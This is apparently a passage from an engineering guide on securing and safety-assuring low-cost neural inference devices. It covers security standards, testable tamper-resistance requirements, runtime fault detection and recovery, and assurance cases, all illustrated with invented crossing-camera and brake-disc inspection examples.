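| Integrity of software and safety settings | Check at start-up | Check at start-up and periodically | Check cryptographically at start-up and periodically |
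| Boot process | Check integrity | Check integrity | Use secure boot |
| Origin of software | No requirement | Verify at installation | Verify at installation with a signature or equivalent |
| Changes | Require authorisation | Require authorisation | Require specific privileges |
| Physical tampering | Make it detectable | Make it detectable | Make it detectable |

The requirement in the last row is easy to meet. A broken seal shows that someone opened the housing, but it does not stop a disturbance through the housing or the power cable. The integrity checks at levels 1 and 2 also need care, because the draft gives ordinary checksums as an example. A checksum catches accidental damage, but someone who replaces the model can calculate a matching checksum.

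Approach B uses IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. CENELEC selects requirements from it, mostly at the second of its four security levels, which is meant to resist deliberate attacks by people with simple means and few resources. That level is not meant to resist an attacker with a pulse generator and detailed knowledge of the chip. For an unattended roadside cabinet, the buyer may want to specify the third level.

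The crossing camera isn't machinery, so EN 50742 doesn't cover it, but the engineer can borrow the levels and use IEC 62443 directly. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers nearly all products with digital elements, including the cameras on both invented systems. Its reporting duties began in September 2026, and manufacturers must comply in full by 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must warn the authorities within 24 hours, even for products sold before the full rules apply.

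A certificate under IEC 62443 won't necessarily satisfy the Act. According to Automation World's *Beckhoff Products Meet Growing CRA and Machinery Regulations*, the control-system maker Beckhoff considers these international standards insufficient on their own and is helping to develop a European version.

### Requirements that a tester can check

Each requirement below has a test that a device can fail, because a tester cannot measure a requirement as vague as "The device shall be secure." In IEC 62443-4-2, the part of the IEC 62443 series that covers components, CR marks a general component requirement and EDR marks a requirement for embedded devices.

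| Requirement | Test | Draft EN 50742, Approach A | IEC 62443-4-2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model and firmware | Change one byte in the weights, the settings and the firmware in turn. The device must refuse each file | Levels 2 and 3 | CR 3.4 | Protect programs and settings from unauthorised changes |
| Secure boot | Install an unsigned boot program. The device must not run it | Level 3 | EDR 3.14 | Protect programs and settings from unauthorised changes |
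| Closed debug ports | Connect a standard debugging tool to a production unit. It must not be able to read or write memory | Remove unnecessary interfaces | EDR 2.13 | Limit exposed interfaces |
| Tamper-evident housing | Mix ten reclosed housings with ten untouched ones. An inspector must find all ten | Levels 1 to 3 | EDR 3.11 | Not named separately |
| Logged changes | Replace the model, change a setting and delete the log. Each action must leave a record | Keep records for five years | CR 2.8, CR 2.9 | Record changes and access |
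| Separate passwords and keys | Use one unit's credentials on another, which must refuse them | Unique authentication at level 3 | CR 1.5, EDR 3.12 | Prevent unauthorised access |
| Safe updates | Cut the power halfway through an update. The device must restart with a complete old or new version | Log each update | EDR 3.10 | Provide security updates |

Approach B in the December draft leaves out the IEC 62443 requirements in the last two rows, so a buyer should ask for them separately.

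In secure boot, a program fixed in the chip checks the signature of the next program before running it, and each program then checks the one after. These checks have to include the model. On the STM32N6, a secure boot that checks only the code would let someone replace the weights in external flash. The specification should also require the device to reject an old signed version with a known flaw, unless the owner authorises it.

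Fault attacks can bypass secure boot, as Liu and colleagues note. For a roadside device, the test house should therefore repeat the boot test while disturbing the chip and its power supply, and report how many attempts it made. Start-up checks can't detect later changes in memory, so the device must also check its memory while the network runs.

The five-year log period may be too short for the brake-disc line. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person can generally bring a claim up to ten years after the product went on the market. If a disc breaks in its eighth year, the record of who changed the classifier's settings may already be gone. Keeping the records for at least ten years takes little storage, since each is only a few lines of text.

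### Handling keys and choosing who may sign

The supplier signs each release with a private key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key that can't create signatures. Trust in the signature depends on how well the private key is controlled. The private key should never be on the device, where someone who opens one cabinet might extract it and sign files for the whole fleet.

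The buyer can ask the supplier to keep the signing key in dedicated hardware, require two people to approve each release, and use a different key for test versions. The supplier also needs a tested way to replace a stolen key. During the acceptance trial, the supplier can revoke a test key and show that the device then rejects files signed with it.

Signatures can't rule out the hidden behaviour that Hommes and colleagues demonstrated, because a supplier may unknowingly sign an altered model. An easy partial remedy is for the assessor to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact file that passed the tests, and for the buyer to compare it with the installed file. The comparison reveals any edit to the weights between assessment and delivery.

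Tampering during training is harder to find because the file that the assessor tests already contains it. Records of where the training images came from and who changed them would help an investigator, but they wouldn't prove the data was clean. If the function is important enough, a second channel from another supplier gives better protection, since an attacker would have to compromise both.

### Matching support to the service life

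Industrial machines often stay in use for 20 years or more, according to IBF Solutions. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. A supplier that offers a road authority five years of support for a camera with a planned life of 15 should have to explain the difference, because the camera would go without security fixes for its last ten years.

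The contract should state the date on which support ends, and the owner should compare it each year with the planned removal date. If the supplier might close, a third party can hold the source code, the build tools and a way to transfer signing authority to the owner. Without that authority, secure boot would prevent a replacement supplier from installing a fix.

Long support also depends on the hardware. NVIDIA rates even the industrial version of the AGX Orin for ten years of operation, so a machine built to last 20 years will need its inference device replaced at least once. If that device is a separate module with documented connections, the owner can replace it without rebuilding the machine, although the new hardware will need its own fault tests.

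### When security and safety duties conflict

Security measures can slow a safety function. Suppose the crossing camera runs YOLOv8n on an STM32N6, which takes about 38 milliseconds per image, and checks the model's 3.35 MB of weights at 50 MB a second, which takes 67 milliseconds. If the device runs the whole check between two images, the two tasks take 105 milliseconds, but a new image arrives every 100 milliseconds. The designer would have to spread the check over several images. CENELEC requires that countermeasures not harm functional safety, and gives the example of cryptography lengthening response times.

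Access controls can also create safety problems. Locking a service account after several wrong passwords makes a device harder to break into, but the lockout could prevent staff from stopping a machine if stopping it required that account. The emergency stop and the switch that disconnects the crossing camera must therefore work without a login.

The hardest conflict arises when an urgent patch would invalidate a safety approval. For example, the supplier might find a serious flaw in the crossing camera's network software and have a patch ready in two days, but the assessor has approved only the current version and needs eight weeks to review a new one. Installing the patch immediately would mean running a safety function on unassessed software, while waiting would leave a known vulnerability open to attack.

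With a good safe state, the road authority can instead disconnect the camera and run the fixed 15-second clearance until the review ends. At 30 uses an hour around the clock, traffic would lose at most 56 hours of green time over the eight weeks, but slow walkers would keep their protection. The brake-disc line can usually keep inspecting castings with its network cable unplugged, since the camera, classifier and gate all work locally.

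The supplier can make these interruptions rarer by putting the network software on a separate processor, outside the part that the assessor approved. It can also agree on a shorter review for patches that leave the model unchanged. The tester would rerun stored images, confirm that every score matches exactly, measure the longest response time and trigger the safe state. Some assessors may object that a short test could miss a rare timing problem, so the agreement should specify which software changes qualify. A patch that retrains or recompiles the model shouldn't qualify, because it can change the model's outputs.

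## Detecting corrupted inference and recovering

A signature check at start-up can't detect a weight that changes afterwards, so the device also needs checks that work while the network runs. Some of these use only the device's outputs, while others need access to its memory or arithmetic, which many low-cost devices don't provide. Every check misses some faults, so most systems will need more than one.

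### Timeouts and restarts

The host computer starts a timer each time it sends an image to the device. If no result arrives in time, the host puts the machine into its safe state, cuts and restores the device's power, reloads the model and runs a test image before resuming normal operation. Kučerák and colleagues recommend a time limit slightly longer than the slowest normal inference. For a network that takes 38 milliseconds, the limit might be 60 milliseconds, compared with 5 seconds in their trials.

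A timeout catches hangs, lost USB connections and crashes of the device's software, and it costs little more than a power switch. The main trials on the Neural Compute Stick 2 included 313 hangs, and Kučerák and colleagues report that a power cycle cleared every hang they saw. Elsewhere they mention automatic recovery from "many" hangs, so someone may have had to reconnect the stick by hand after some of them. A roadside cabinet is unattended, so the crossing must be able to stay in its safe state until a technician arrives.

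A timeout cannot detect a wrong answer that arrives on time, such as the 39 consecutive "bird" results from the board in the proton beam. The host can also freeze, so it needs its own timer on a separate circuit.

### Reference images

The host stores a few images and the uncorrupted network's outputs for them. At regular intervals, it sends one of these images to the device and compares the result with the stored output. A mismatch suggests that the weights, instructions or settings have changed. The check doesn't require access to the device's memory, so it is the practical choice for the Neural Compute Stick 2, whose software can't read the weights back.

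A reference image reveals a fault only if the fault changes the output for that image. Kučerák and colleagues didn't measure how many corruptions the check would catch, but their recordings allow a rough estimate. Of 22 persistent corruptions in ResNet-50, 12 made the network assign every image to the same class, and almost any reference image would expose them. With the other 10, the corrupted network still gave the same class as the healthy one for about 23% of images. Checking the class of one image would therefore miss about one in ten corruptions (10 × 0.23 / 22). Checking three images would miss about 0.6%, if each image had an independent chance of revealing the fault.

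A corrupted crack classifier will often be right by chance because it chooses between only two classes, whereas ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000. A classifier stuck on "sound" gives the correct answer for every sound reference image, so the brake-disc line needs cracked reference images as well.

Comparing all the output scores is much more sensitive than comparing only the predicted class. A healthy integer network normally produces identical scores each time it runs on the same image, so even a small difference points to a fault. A corruption then goes undetected only if it leaves every score for that image unchanged, though it may still cause errors on other images.

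Testing with stored images bypasses the camera, so it can't reveal oil on the lens. A worker can test the whole camera, along with the lamp and the gate, by placing a real cracked casting on the belt once a shift. Both tests usually miss transient faults, which are gone before the test begins.

Ending the clearance early after ten "clear" results is the risky decision, so the host can also run the network on a stored image of a pedestrian and shorten the clearance only if the network detects the person. Each inference takes 38 milliseconds, so the extra one fits into the 100 milliseconds between camera images.

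### How often to check the brake-disc line

Suppose a corruption makes the classifier pass every casting. The line inspects 7,200 castings an hour, and 0.1% are cracked, so 7.2 cracked discs escape each hour, and up to about 173 in a day. If the host runs the classifier on a reference image of a cracked disc every 10 seconds, at most 20 castings pass before the check catches the fault. They contain 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 cracked discs on average, so about 50 such corruptions would release one cracked disc. The check adds one inference for every 20 castings.

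The figure changes if each check misses a share *m* of corruptions. With a different image each time, a corruption that escapes one check may fail the next. If the chances are independent, it lasts for an average of 1/(1 − *m*) checks, and the number of cracked discs that escape is

E = 0.02 / (1 − *m*)

With the same image every time, a corruption that escapes once will go on escaping. It then lasts until something else reveals it after *T* hours:

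E = (1 − *m*) × 0.02 + *m* × 7.2 × *T*

The table gives the average number of cracked discs that escape per corruption, assuming that the corruption begins just after a check.

| Share missed by one check | Different image each time | Same image, shift test after 8 hours | Same image, no other test for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 5.8 | 17 |
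| 23% | 0.026 | 13 | 40 |

The two right-hand columns are pessimistic because they are calculated as if every cracked disc gets through when the check misses a corruption. Varying the images reduces escapes far more than checking more often. With a 10% miss share and a single image, 17 cracked discs escape, and checking every 5 seconds instead of every 10 barely changes that number. Rotating the images reduces it to 0.022.

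### Checksums over weights

A checksum is a short number that a fixed formula produces from a block of data. The supplier calculates one for each layer's weights before delivery. While the network runs, the device recalculates each checksum from the weights in memory and compares it with the supplier's value. Unlike a reference image, a checksum can reveal a changed weight before it affects any answer, and it shows which layer to reload.

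A checksum that adds up the weights misses errors that cancel, such as one 8-bit weight rising by 128 while another falls by 128. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a standard formula for detecting accidental errors, catches every single-bit flip and misses about 1 in 4.3 billion random corruptions.

*NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) measured the overhead of weight checksums on a Jetson Nano. The checksums increased the networks' memory use by 1.6% to 1.8%. When a checksum failed, however, the device fetched uncorrupted weights from disk, which took long enough that it missed some deadlines at 4 images a second.

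Small devices can spread the check over several images. If the crossing camera takes an image every 100 milliseconds and spends 10 of those milliseconds reading weights at 50 MB a second, it checks all 3.35 MB of YOLOv8n in seven images, or 0.7 seconds.

The checksum must cover the same copy of the weights that the network uses, because the copy in internal memory can be corrupted even when the checksum for the external flash is correct. The instructions and settings need checksums too. Even then, checksums can't detect wrong activations or faulty arithmetic.

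### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When one bit flips, the checks fail for exactly the groups that contain it. This pattern identifies the bit, so the memory can flip it back. If two bits in the same word flip, the pattern shows that an error occurred but not which bits flipped.

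*SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that error-correcting code (ECC) protection uses 10% to 20% more memory and reduces performance by 2% to 3%, and that many off-the-shelf GPUs lack it. ECC is the simplest defence against single bit flips caused by neutrons because it needs no change to the network. The device should also regularly read and rewrite all its memory, including words the program seldom uses, so that one flip is corrected before a second occurs in the same word.

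Three or more flips in a word can defeat the error-correcting code. The magnetic pulses that Breier and colleagues applied to a memory chip changed at least 6% of the bits on average, which would mean about four in each 72-bit word. The code also leaves the arithmetic unprotected. In the neutron tests on GPUs, the errors that remained with error correction on were more likely to be critical.

### Limits on activation values

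The device compares each activation with the smallest and largest values that a fault-free network produced in the same layer. In ResNet-50, the upper limits ranged from 1 to 45, so this check immediately catches a weight that jumps to 10^38.

Geissler and colleagues built an early safety argument for neural networks on this check in 2021. It has three parts: the check detects harmful faults, a repair limits their effect, and the errors that remain are no more dangerous than before. They express the risk as a sum over fault types:

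Risk = Σ P(fault) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(repair))] × severity

Adding the two terms in the brackets slightly overstates the risk, which is the cautious direction.

The detection rate was above 99% for single bit flips. Of the repairs tested, replacing every out-of-range activation with zero was among the best. With ten faults in its weights, an unprotected network misclassified at least half of the images it normally got right, and this repair reduced that share to about 1% or less. Reducing out-of-range activations to the limit worked less well for weight faults.

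The third part used ResNet-50 to sort traffic-camera pictures into 11 classes, such as pedestrian, car and background. Geissler and colleagues counted an error as dangerous if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example from pedestrian to background. Activation faults most often caused objects to be misclassified as background, which is also the dangerous direction at the crossing. Replacing the bad values with zero prevented more than 91% of cases of the most common dangerous confusion caused by activation faults, and more than 99% of cases of the most common one caused by weight faults.

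The argument applies to 32-bit floating-point networks, and the team flipped the bits in software. A range check adds little protection on most 8-bit devices because their number format already limits the activations.

### Checksums over matrix products

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a checksum can test each product. For example, the activations might have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights might have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The weight rows add up to 11 and 15, and the supplier stores these sums. Multiplying the activations by the stored sums gives the expected sum of each row of the product.

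| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Sum of the row | Predicted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 | 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 |

Suppose a fault flips one bit of the 50, changing it to 18. Row 2 then adds up to 61 instead of 93, a shortfall of 32. The same calculation for columns predicts 62 and 72, but column 2 adds up to 40, which is also 32 short. The error must be where row 2 and column 2 meet, and adding 32 to that entry corrects it.

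The stored sums also expose a corrupted weight. If the 8 becomes 0, the rows of the product add up to 25 and 61, while the stored sums still predict 41 and 93. But if the device recalculates the weight sums from its corrupted memory, it gets 11 and 7, which predict 25 and 61, so the check misses the fault.

Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, and the row check adds 4, or 50%. For 100 by 100 matrices, it adds 10,000 multiplications to the original 1,000,000, or 1%. The check misses errors that cancel within a row, activations that were already wrong before the multiplication, and faults in the steps between matrix multiplications. In an 8-bit network, the check must also run before the sums are rounded back to 8 bits, and an existing neural processor may not let software read them at that point.

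### Repeating the inference or adding devices

Running the same image twice and comparing the scores catches most transient faults, because the second run is unlikely to suffer the same one. If the scores differ, the device can run the image a third time and use the majority result. The crossing camera could routinely run each image twice, since two inferences take 76 of its 100 milliseconds. Repetition misses persistent corruption, which usually gives the same wrong answer both times.

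A second device with its own copy of the model also catches persistent corruption. If the two devices' answers disagree, the system moves to its safe state. With three devices, a majority vote lets the system keep running while the device that disagrees restarts. Kučerák and colleagues recommend extra devices for corruption that changes only a few answers, because a reference image will seldom be one of the inputs affected. Redundancy requires two or three times the hardware, plus a reliable component to compare the answers. Identical devices still share any model error, and a tampered update can reach all of them.

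Keeping three copies of the network on one device is cheaper but slows inference. On a 100-category task on the Jetson Nano, with a limit of 200 milliseconds per image, an unprotected network reached nearly 75% accuracy. With triple redundancy, only a smaller network could meet the time limit, and it reached about 67%.

### Two different models

Rajagede and colleagues replaced the three identical copies with two networks that have the same structure but different weights because they were trained from different random starting points. The device averages their scores, which is usually more accurate than either network alone. It also stores a third set of numbers, the sum of each pair of matching weights, which makes repair possible.

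Suppose two matching weights in two networks are 50 and −20, so the stored sum is 30. If a bit flip turns the 50 into −78, the pair adds up to −98, which no longer matches the stored sum. A checksum for each network shows which one has changed. The device runs the healthy network alone until it has time to subtract −20 from 30 and recover the 50. This restores whole numbers exactly, but rounding may change the last digits of floating-point numbers.

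The method, called NAPER, was about 40% faster than triple redundancy, with or without faults, and 4.2% more accurate at the tightest time limits. It missed no deadlines in a test at 4 images a second. The accuracy gain comes from averaging two models, so it is weak evidence of fault resistance. NAPER also needs about 200% extra memory, as triple redundancy does, so a device that can barely hold one network can't use it.

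NAPER checks only stored weights, and it can't repair a layer if faults hit more than one of the three sets of numbers. Its two networks don't really vote, because voting needs at least three different models. Healthy models will sometimes disagree, so the designer has to decide how much disagreement to treat as a fault. But different models can catch some model errors, which identical copies never do.

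### Detectors that combine several checks

SAVE, the system that Zheng and colleagues built, protects inference on a GPU in four stages:

1. Before deployment, it works out which bits can change an answer. In ResNet-18, it could safely ignore 76.5% of the weight bits.
2. During inference, it keeps the most sensitive intermediate results in a small part of memory that it assumes to be free from faults.
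3. After each layer, the main processor compares the weights the GPU used with its own copy, while the GPU works on the next layer. Results in ordinary memory also get range checks and a simplified recalculation.
4. If anything differs, the GPU restarts from the faulty layer.

SAVE preserved ResNet-50's accuracy with up to 4,096 flipped bits, whereas three flips in a row reduced the unprotected network's accuracy to below 5%. SAVE's overhead was under 9%, but rose to 10–15% for an image classifier in lower-precision formats, including the 8-bit integers common on cheap devices. It also used 20% more of the main processor's capacity and needed a second copy of the weights.

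These results depend on assumptions that a low-cost device may not meet. SAVE needs about 6 MB of fault-free GPU memory and an intact copy of the weights on the main processor. On a Jetson module, the processor and GPU share memory, so without error correction both copies are exposed to faults. In one of the two tests, the flipped bits were also adjacent, so 4,096 of them would fit into 128 32-bit weights.

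Zheng and colleagues scored error-correcting memory at 0% accuracy after two bit flips because the program stops. That comparison is unfair for the brake-disc line, where stopping is safe if the detected error closes the gate, and the unsafe outcome is a defective disc reported as sound.

Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, start with a test that needs less computation. Their detector adds up the activations after each convolutional layer and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the normal average by more than six standard deviations. They tested it on ResNet-20, a small classifier with ten categories, by holding 4,160 randomly chosen weight bits at a wrong value. This step caught about 98.6% of the faulty inferences that changed the answer. About a third of its alarms came when the answer was still right, but these were useful too because the weight was faulty.

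In the second step, the device checks for doubtful answers. If the gap between the two highest scores is small, it runs a library of test images and compares the results with stored ones. With about 21 images, the detector covered 92.5% of the dangerous faults and 99.67% of the inferences they corrupted.

Turco and colleagues describe the added computation as moderate, but it depends on how often the second step runs. About 5.5% of images triggered that step. Running all 21 test images each time adds 0.055 × 21, or about 1.2 inferences per image, which more than doubles the work. A designer could avoid most of this by running the test images at most once every few seconds. The detector also assumes 32-bit floating-point weights, so an 8-bit device would need new thresholds and tests.

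### Reducing the damage without detecting the fault

Other methods make a fault less harmful. *RAPID-DNN* is for systems that split a network between two or more accelerators. It flips bits in each layer to find the sensitive layers, then searches for a way to divide the layers that balances speed, energy use and accuracy under faults. In simulations of five networks, this improved accuracy under faults by an average of 9.81 percentage points, but increased delay by 2.38% and energy use by 3.34%.

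RAPID-DNN also reduced the expected loss of accuracy by 36.86%. Together, the two averages suggest that the networks still lost about 17 points of accuracy to faults. RAPID-DNN chooses the division before deployment and doesn't look for faults afterwards, so a corrupted weight would remain until another check detected it.

Its forerunner, *AFarePart*, does react during operation, searching for a new division of the layers when accuracy drops by more than a set amount (1% in the tests). The method also needs reference images with known correct answers, because a camera in service can't measure its accuracy without them. The search in the tests ran for 60 rounds with 60 candidates each, which is a lot of computation for a small device.

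In *Improved robustness of FPGA dataflow accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Noto (2025) flipped bits in the activations during the last stage of training so that the network learned to tolerate such errors. This can reduce wrong answers, but it does not alert the host to faults.

### Which protections have faced real faults

Few of these results come from chips that something physical had disturbed.

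| Protection | How the testers caused the faults | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Restart and model reload, Kučerák and colleagues | Magnetic pulses | Neural Compute Stick 2 |
| Error-correcting memory, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues | Neutron beam | Tesla K40 GPU |
| Activation limits, Geissler and colleagues | Bit flips in software | Desktop GPUs |
| SAVE, Zheng and colleagues | Bit flips in software | Desktop, server and embedded GPUs |
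| NAPER, Rajagede and colleagues | Bit flips in software | Jetson Nano |
| DOC, Turco and colleagues | Stuck weight bits in software | Workstation GPU |
| Placing layers, *RAPID-DNN* | Bit flips in software | Models of two accelerators |
| Training with faults, Noto | Software, then an error-injecting circuit | Programmable-logic board |

Faults injected by software can be unrealistic even on a real Jetson, because a program that edits weights leaves the checking code intact, while a real disturbance could stop both the check and the network. This is a reason to run checks on the host or a separate processor.

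### Recovering the device

When a check fails, the order of the steps matters, because a restart erases the evidence:

1. Move to the safe state. The brake-disc line closes its gate, and the crossing returns to a fixed 15 seconds.
2. Save the wrong scores, the time, the temperature and the supply voltage.
3. Reload the model from a copy with a correct checksum, then run every reference image.
4. If any score still differs, cut the power, restart and repeat the test.
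5. If the test fails again, keep the safe state and replace the device.

The main trials on the stick produced 378 persistent corruptions, and a reload cleared every one. By the 3/*n* rule, reloading should fail in fewer than about 1% of similar cases. This estimate doesn't cover permanent faults, which a reload can't repair.

A designer can also reload the model on a schedule. An hourly reload limits any corruption of the loaded model to an hour, or 7.2 cracked discs. On an Edge TPU, the program has to force the weights to transfer again, because the software otherwise reuses cached weights whose token still matches.

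If random corruptions occur at a rate of 1,000 FIT, the probability of a second one within 30 days of the first is only about 0.07%. A device that needs two reloads in a month therefore probably has an intermittent fault or a nearby source of disturbance, and someone should investigate before it goes back into service.

### Quarantining castings that have already passed

A failed check does not show when the classifier went wrong, so every casting since the last successful check is suspect. If checks run every 10 seconds and the belt moves at 1 metre a second, that is 20 castings spread over 10 metres of belt.

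The line can hold those 20 castings on the belt or in trays until the next check passes. If that check catches a corruption, the line releases no cracked discs because of it. The factory can also hold castings for two checks instead of one, so that a corruption affects released castings only if both checks miss it. If each check uses a different image and misses 10% of corruptions, the chance of this is 1%.

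During a 5-second restart, another 10 castings go into the quarantine bin, leaving about 30 to deal with. If the line has saved their images, a healthy device can classify all 30 again in little more than a second, though it will still miss its usual 2% of cracked castings.

If the reference images miss a corruption and only the shift test reveals it, the suspect batch is much larger and may contain 57,600 castings. The factory can rerun the saved images on a healthy device and look for the first score that differs from the saved one, which shows roughly when the corruption began. This works only if each casting carries a serial number or stays in order, so that staff can match it to its image.

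### Matching each outcome to a protection

| Outcome | Protection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Error-correcting memory or weight checksums, so that harmless flips don't build up | Correct the bit, or reload the model at the next break |
| Silent data corruption | Repeated inference, checksums over matrix products, or a second device | Discard the result and run the image again. If the results still differ, divert the casting or keep the full 15 seconds |
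| Persistent corruption | Varied reference images with exact scores, and weight checksums where the memory is readable | Enter the safe state, reload the model, run every reference image, and quarantine castings back to the last good check |
| Device hang | Timeout on the host | Enter the safe state, cut and restore the power, reload the model and run every reference image |

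## Writing and reviewing the assurance case

In an assurance case, the engineer explains how the failure rates, test reports and protections fit together, so that an assessor can look for mistakes. An assurance case about safety is often called a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. Engineers start an assurance case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

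### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "if the camera hangs, the crossing uses the full 15 seconds". Evidence is a record relevant to the claim, such as a report of 50 tests in which a tester cut the camera's power. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, for example that the controller reacts to a real hang as it does to a power cut.

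Counter-evidence, which specialists call a defeater, is any reason to doubt the claim. Here, a hung device might leave its last result on the output line. If that result was "clear", the controller would keep reading "clear" after the camera had stopped working, and 50 tests with the power off would not reveal the problem.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater. The record should state who raised it, which version of the system it concerns, what risk remains after a fix and what should prompt another review. It should also preserve rejected challenges so the next reviewer doesn't have to start again. The template is sensible, but the paper presents only two case studies and leaves user studies for later.

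### Methods for writing one

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents the case as a tree. Boxes called goals contain the claims, strategies show how the engineer divides a claim into smaller ones, and solutions at the bottom point to the evidence. A reviewer can quickly spot a goal with nothing beneath it, but a complete tree can still rest on weak evidence.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 specifies what an assurance case must contain, but not what notation to use or how good the contents must be. UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, lists many topics that a case has to address. It doesn't cover roadside cameras, but an engineer writing a case for one can still use the topics as prompts.

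*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work on a machine-learning component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a GSN argument template for the engineer to fill in. In the deployment stage, the team logs the wrong outputs it expects and claims both that the system will detect them and that it will respond safely.

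AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes its safety requirements as given. It includes a check that the target hardware is suitable, but the example concerns computing power. An engineer who follows AMLAS therefore has to add the argument about hardware faults, using the methods of IEC 61508.

### Published examples

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS case for the pedestrian-detection network in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Thirty-four documents and other items support the case. The team also followed ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. Malfunctions fall under ISO 26262 instead, and the team left out deliberate attacks, so the SMIRK case is mainly an example of how to write the part of an assurance case about model performance.

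The closest published work on hardware faults is still the 2021 argument by Geissler and colleagues, which they call a prototype. They treat the probability of a fault as a fixed property of the hardware and give no value for it, so their results can show that a protection reduces risk but not that the remaining risk meets a limit. They also assume that the system can repeat the inference or use a fallback whenever a calculation overflows.

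Two more recent papers can help structure the argument. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) pattern for an object detector in automated valet parking and calculates how much confidence the evidence supports. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a "dependability argument", which bases the claim that the system is safe on fault tolerance and a safe fallback.

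A complete public assurance case that covers hardware faults in a neural inference device is hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Liability may be one reason, as Borg and colleagues report that industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names on anything that could suggest liability.

### The crossing case

This example and its figures are invented. The road authority has added a thermal camera from another supplier, with its own neural network. The clearance lasts 15 seconds by default. The controller may end it early, after at least 10 seconds, only if both cameras have reported "clear" ten times in a row. Between live images, the host runs stored images through the ordinary camera's network and checks all the scores. If a score is wrong or a result is late, the crossing uses the full 15 seconds.

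A "slow crossing" is one in which the pedestrian needs between 10 and 15 seconds. If 1 in 20 of the 30 uses an hour is slow, there are about 13,140 slow crossings a year. The top claim is that the system cuts short fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, or about 13 a year. Drivers may still wait for the pedestrian, but the authority counts every such crossing as a failure. Four claims support the top one:

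| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Counter-evidence to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model performance: the two networks cut short fewer than 1 in 1,000 slow crossings | 4,000 recorded slow crossings, none cut short | The recordings represent the people and weather at this site | The recordings contain no snow |
| Chance faults: dangerous hardware failures escape the checks at a rate below 100 FIT | Failure data from the supplier, and pulse tests | The memory has error correction, and the stored images reveal 90% of dangerous failures | Ageing may cause different faults from pulses |
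| Tampering: nobody can change the model, settings or view without authority | Tests with altered files, debugging tools and a turned camera | Only authorised staff can open the cabinet | Someone may copy a key |
| Response: after a failed check, the crossing uses the full 15 seconds | 300 faults caused in the complete system | The controller ignores old results | A hung device may leave "clear" on its output |

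**Model performance.** During the trial, the signals used a fixed 15 seconds, and the cameras recorded what they would have done without controlling the signals. Hawkins and colleagues call this a shadow deployment. The ordinary camera alone would have cut short 40 of the 4,000 slow crossings, but the thermal camera detected the pedestrian in all 40, so the pair would have cut short none. By the 3/*n* rule, the pair would cut short fewer than 0.075% of slow crossings, with 95% confidence.

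Recording 4,000 slow crossings at one site takes about 16 weeks, so the trial can easily miss a season. Until the authority has trial results from snowy weather, it can set the host to use the full 15 seconds whenever the temperature is near freezing.

Among chance faults, lasting failures matter more than transient ones. The controller needs ten "clear" results in a row, so a transient fault in one inference can't end the clearance by itself.

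| Invented figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Dangerous failures of the inference device, with error-correcting memory | 400 FIT |
| Dangerous failures of the inference device, without error-correcting memory | 1,000 FIT |
| Safe failures of the inference device | 400 FIT |
| Share of the device's dangerous failures that the stored images reveal | 90% |
| Share of revealed failures that lead to the full 15 seconds | 99% |
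| Undetected dangerous failures in the rest of the ordinary camera's equipment | 30 FIT |
| Limit for the ordinary camera and its equipment | 100 FIT, a tenth of the upper limit of SIL 2 |

The checks and the response together deal with 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1% of the device's dangerous failures. The remaining 10.9% of 400 FIT is about 44 FIT. Adding 30 FIT for the rest of the equipment gives 74 FIT, which is within the limit.

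The 90% figure is partly a judgement. The stored images revealed all 100 corruptions in the pulse tests, but the engineer claims a lower detection rate because of the doubt about ageing.

The testers tried each of the tampering attacks in the specification, from a changed byte in the weights to an unauthorised update. They also turned the ordinary camera towards an empty pavement. The host detected that two painted marks on the kerb had moved in the image and selected the full 15 seconds.

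**Response.** The 300 faults included hangs, corrupted weights, loose cables and late results. In some trials, the device hung right after reporting "clear", so the tests covered the problem of old results raised as counter-evidence. All 300 faults led to the full 15 seconds, so the response fails in fewer than about 1% of similar cases.

### The result

A technician tests each camera separately once a month, so a failure that escapes the automatic checks lasts 15 days on average. At 74 FIT, the ordinary camera spends about 0.003% of its time with such a failure. The engineer assumes that every slow crossing during that time is cut short, even though the thermal camera would probably prevent this in many cases.

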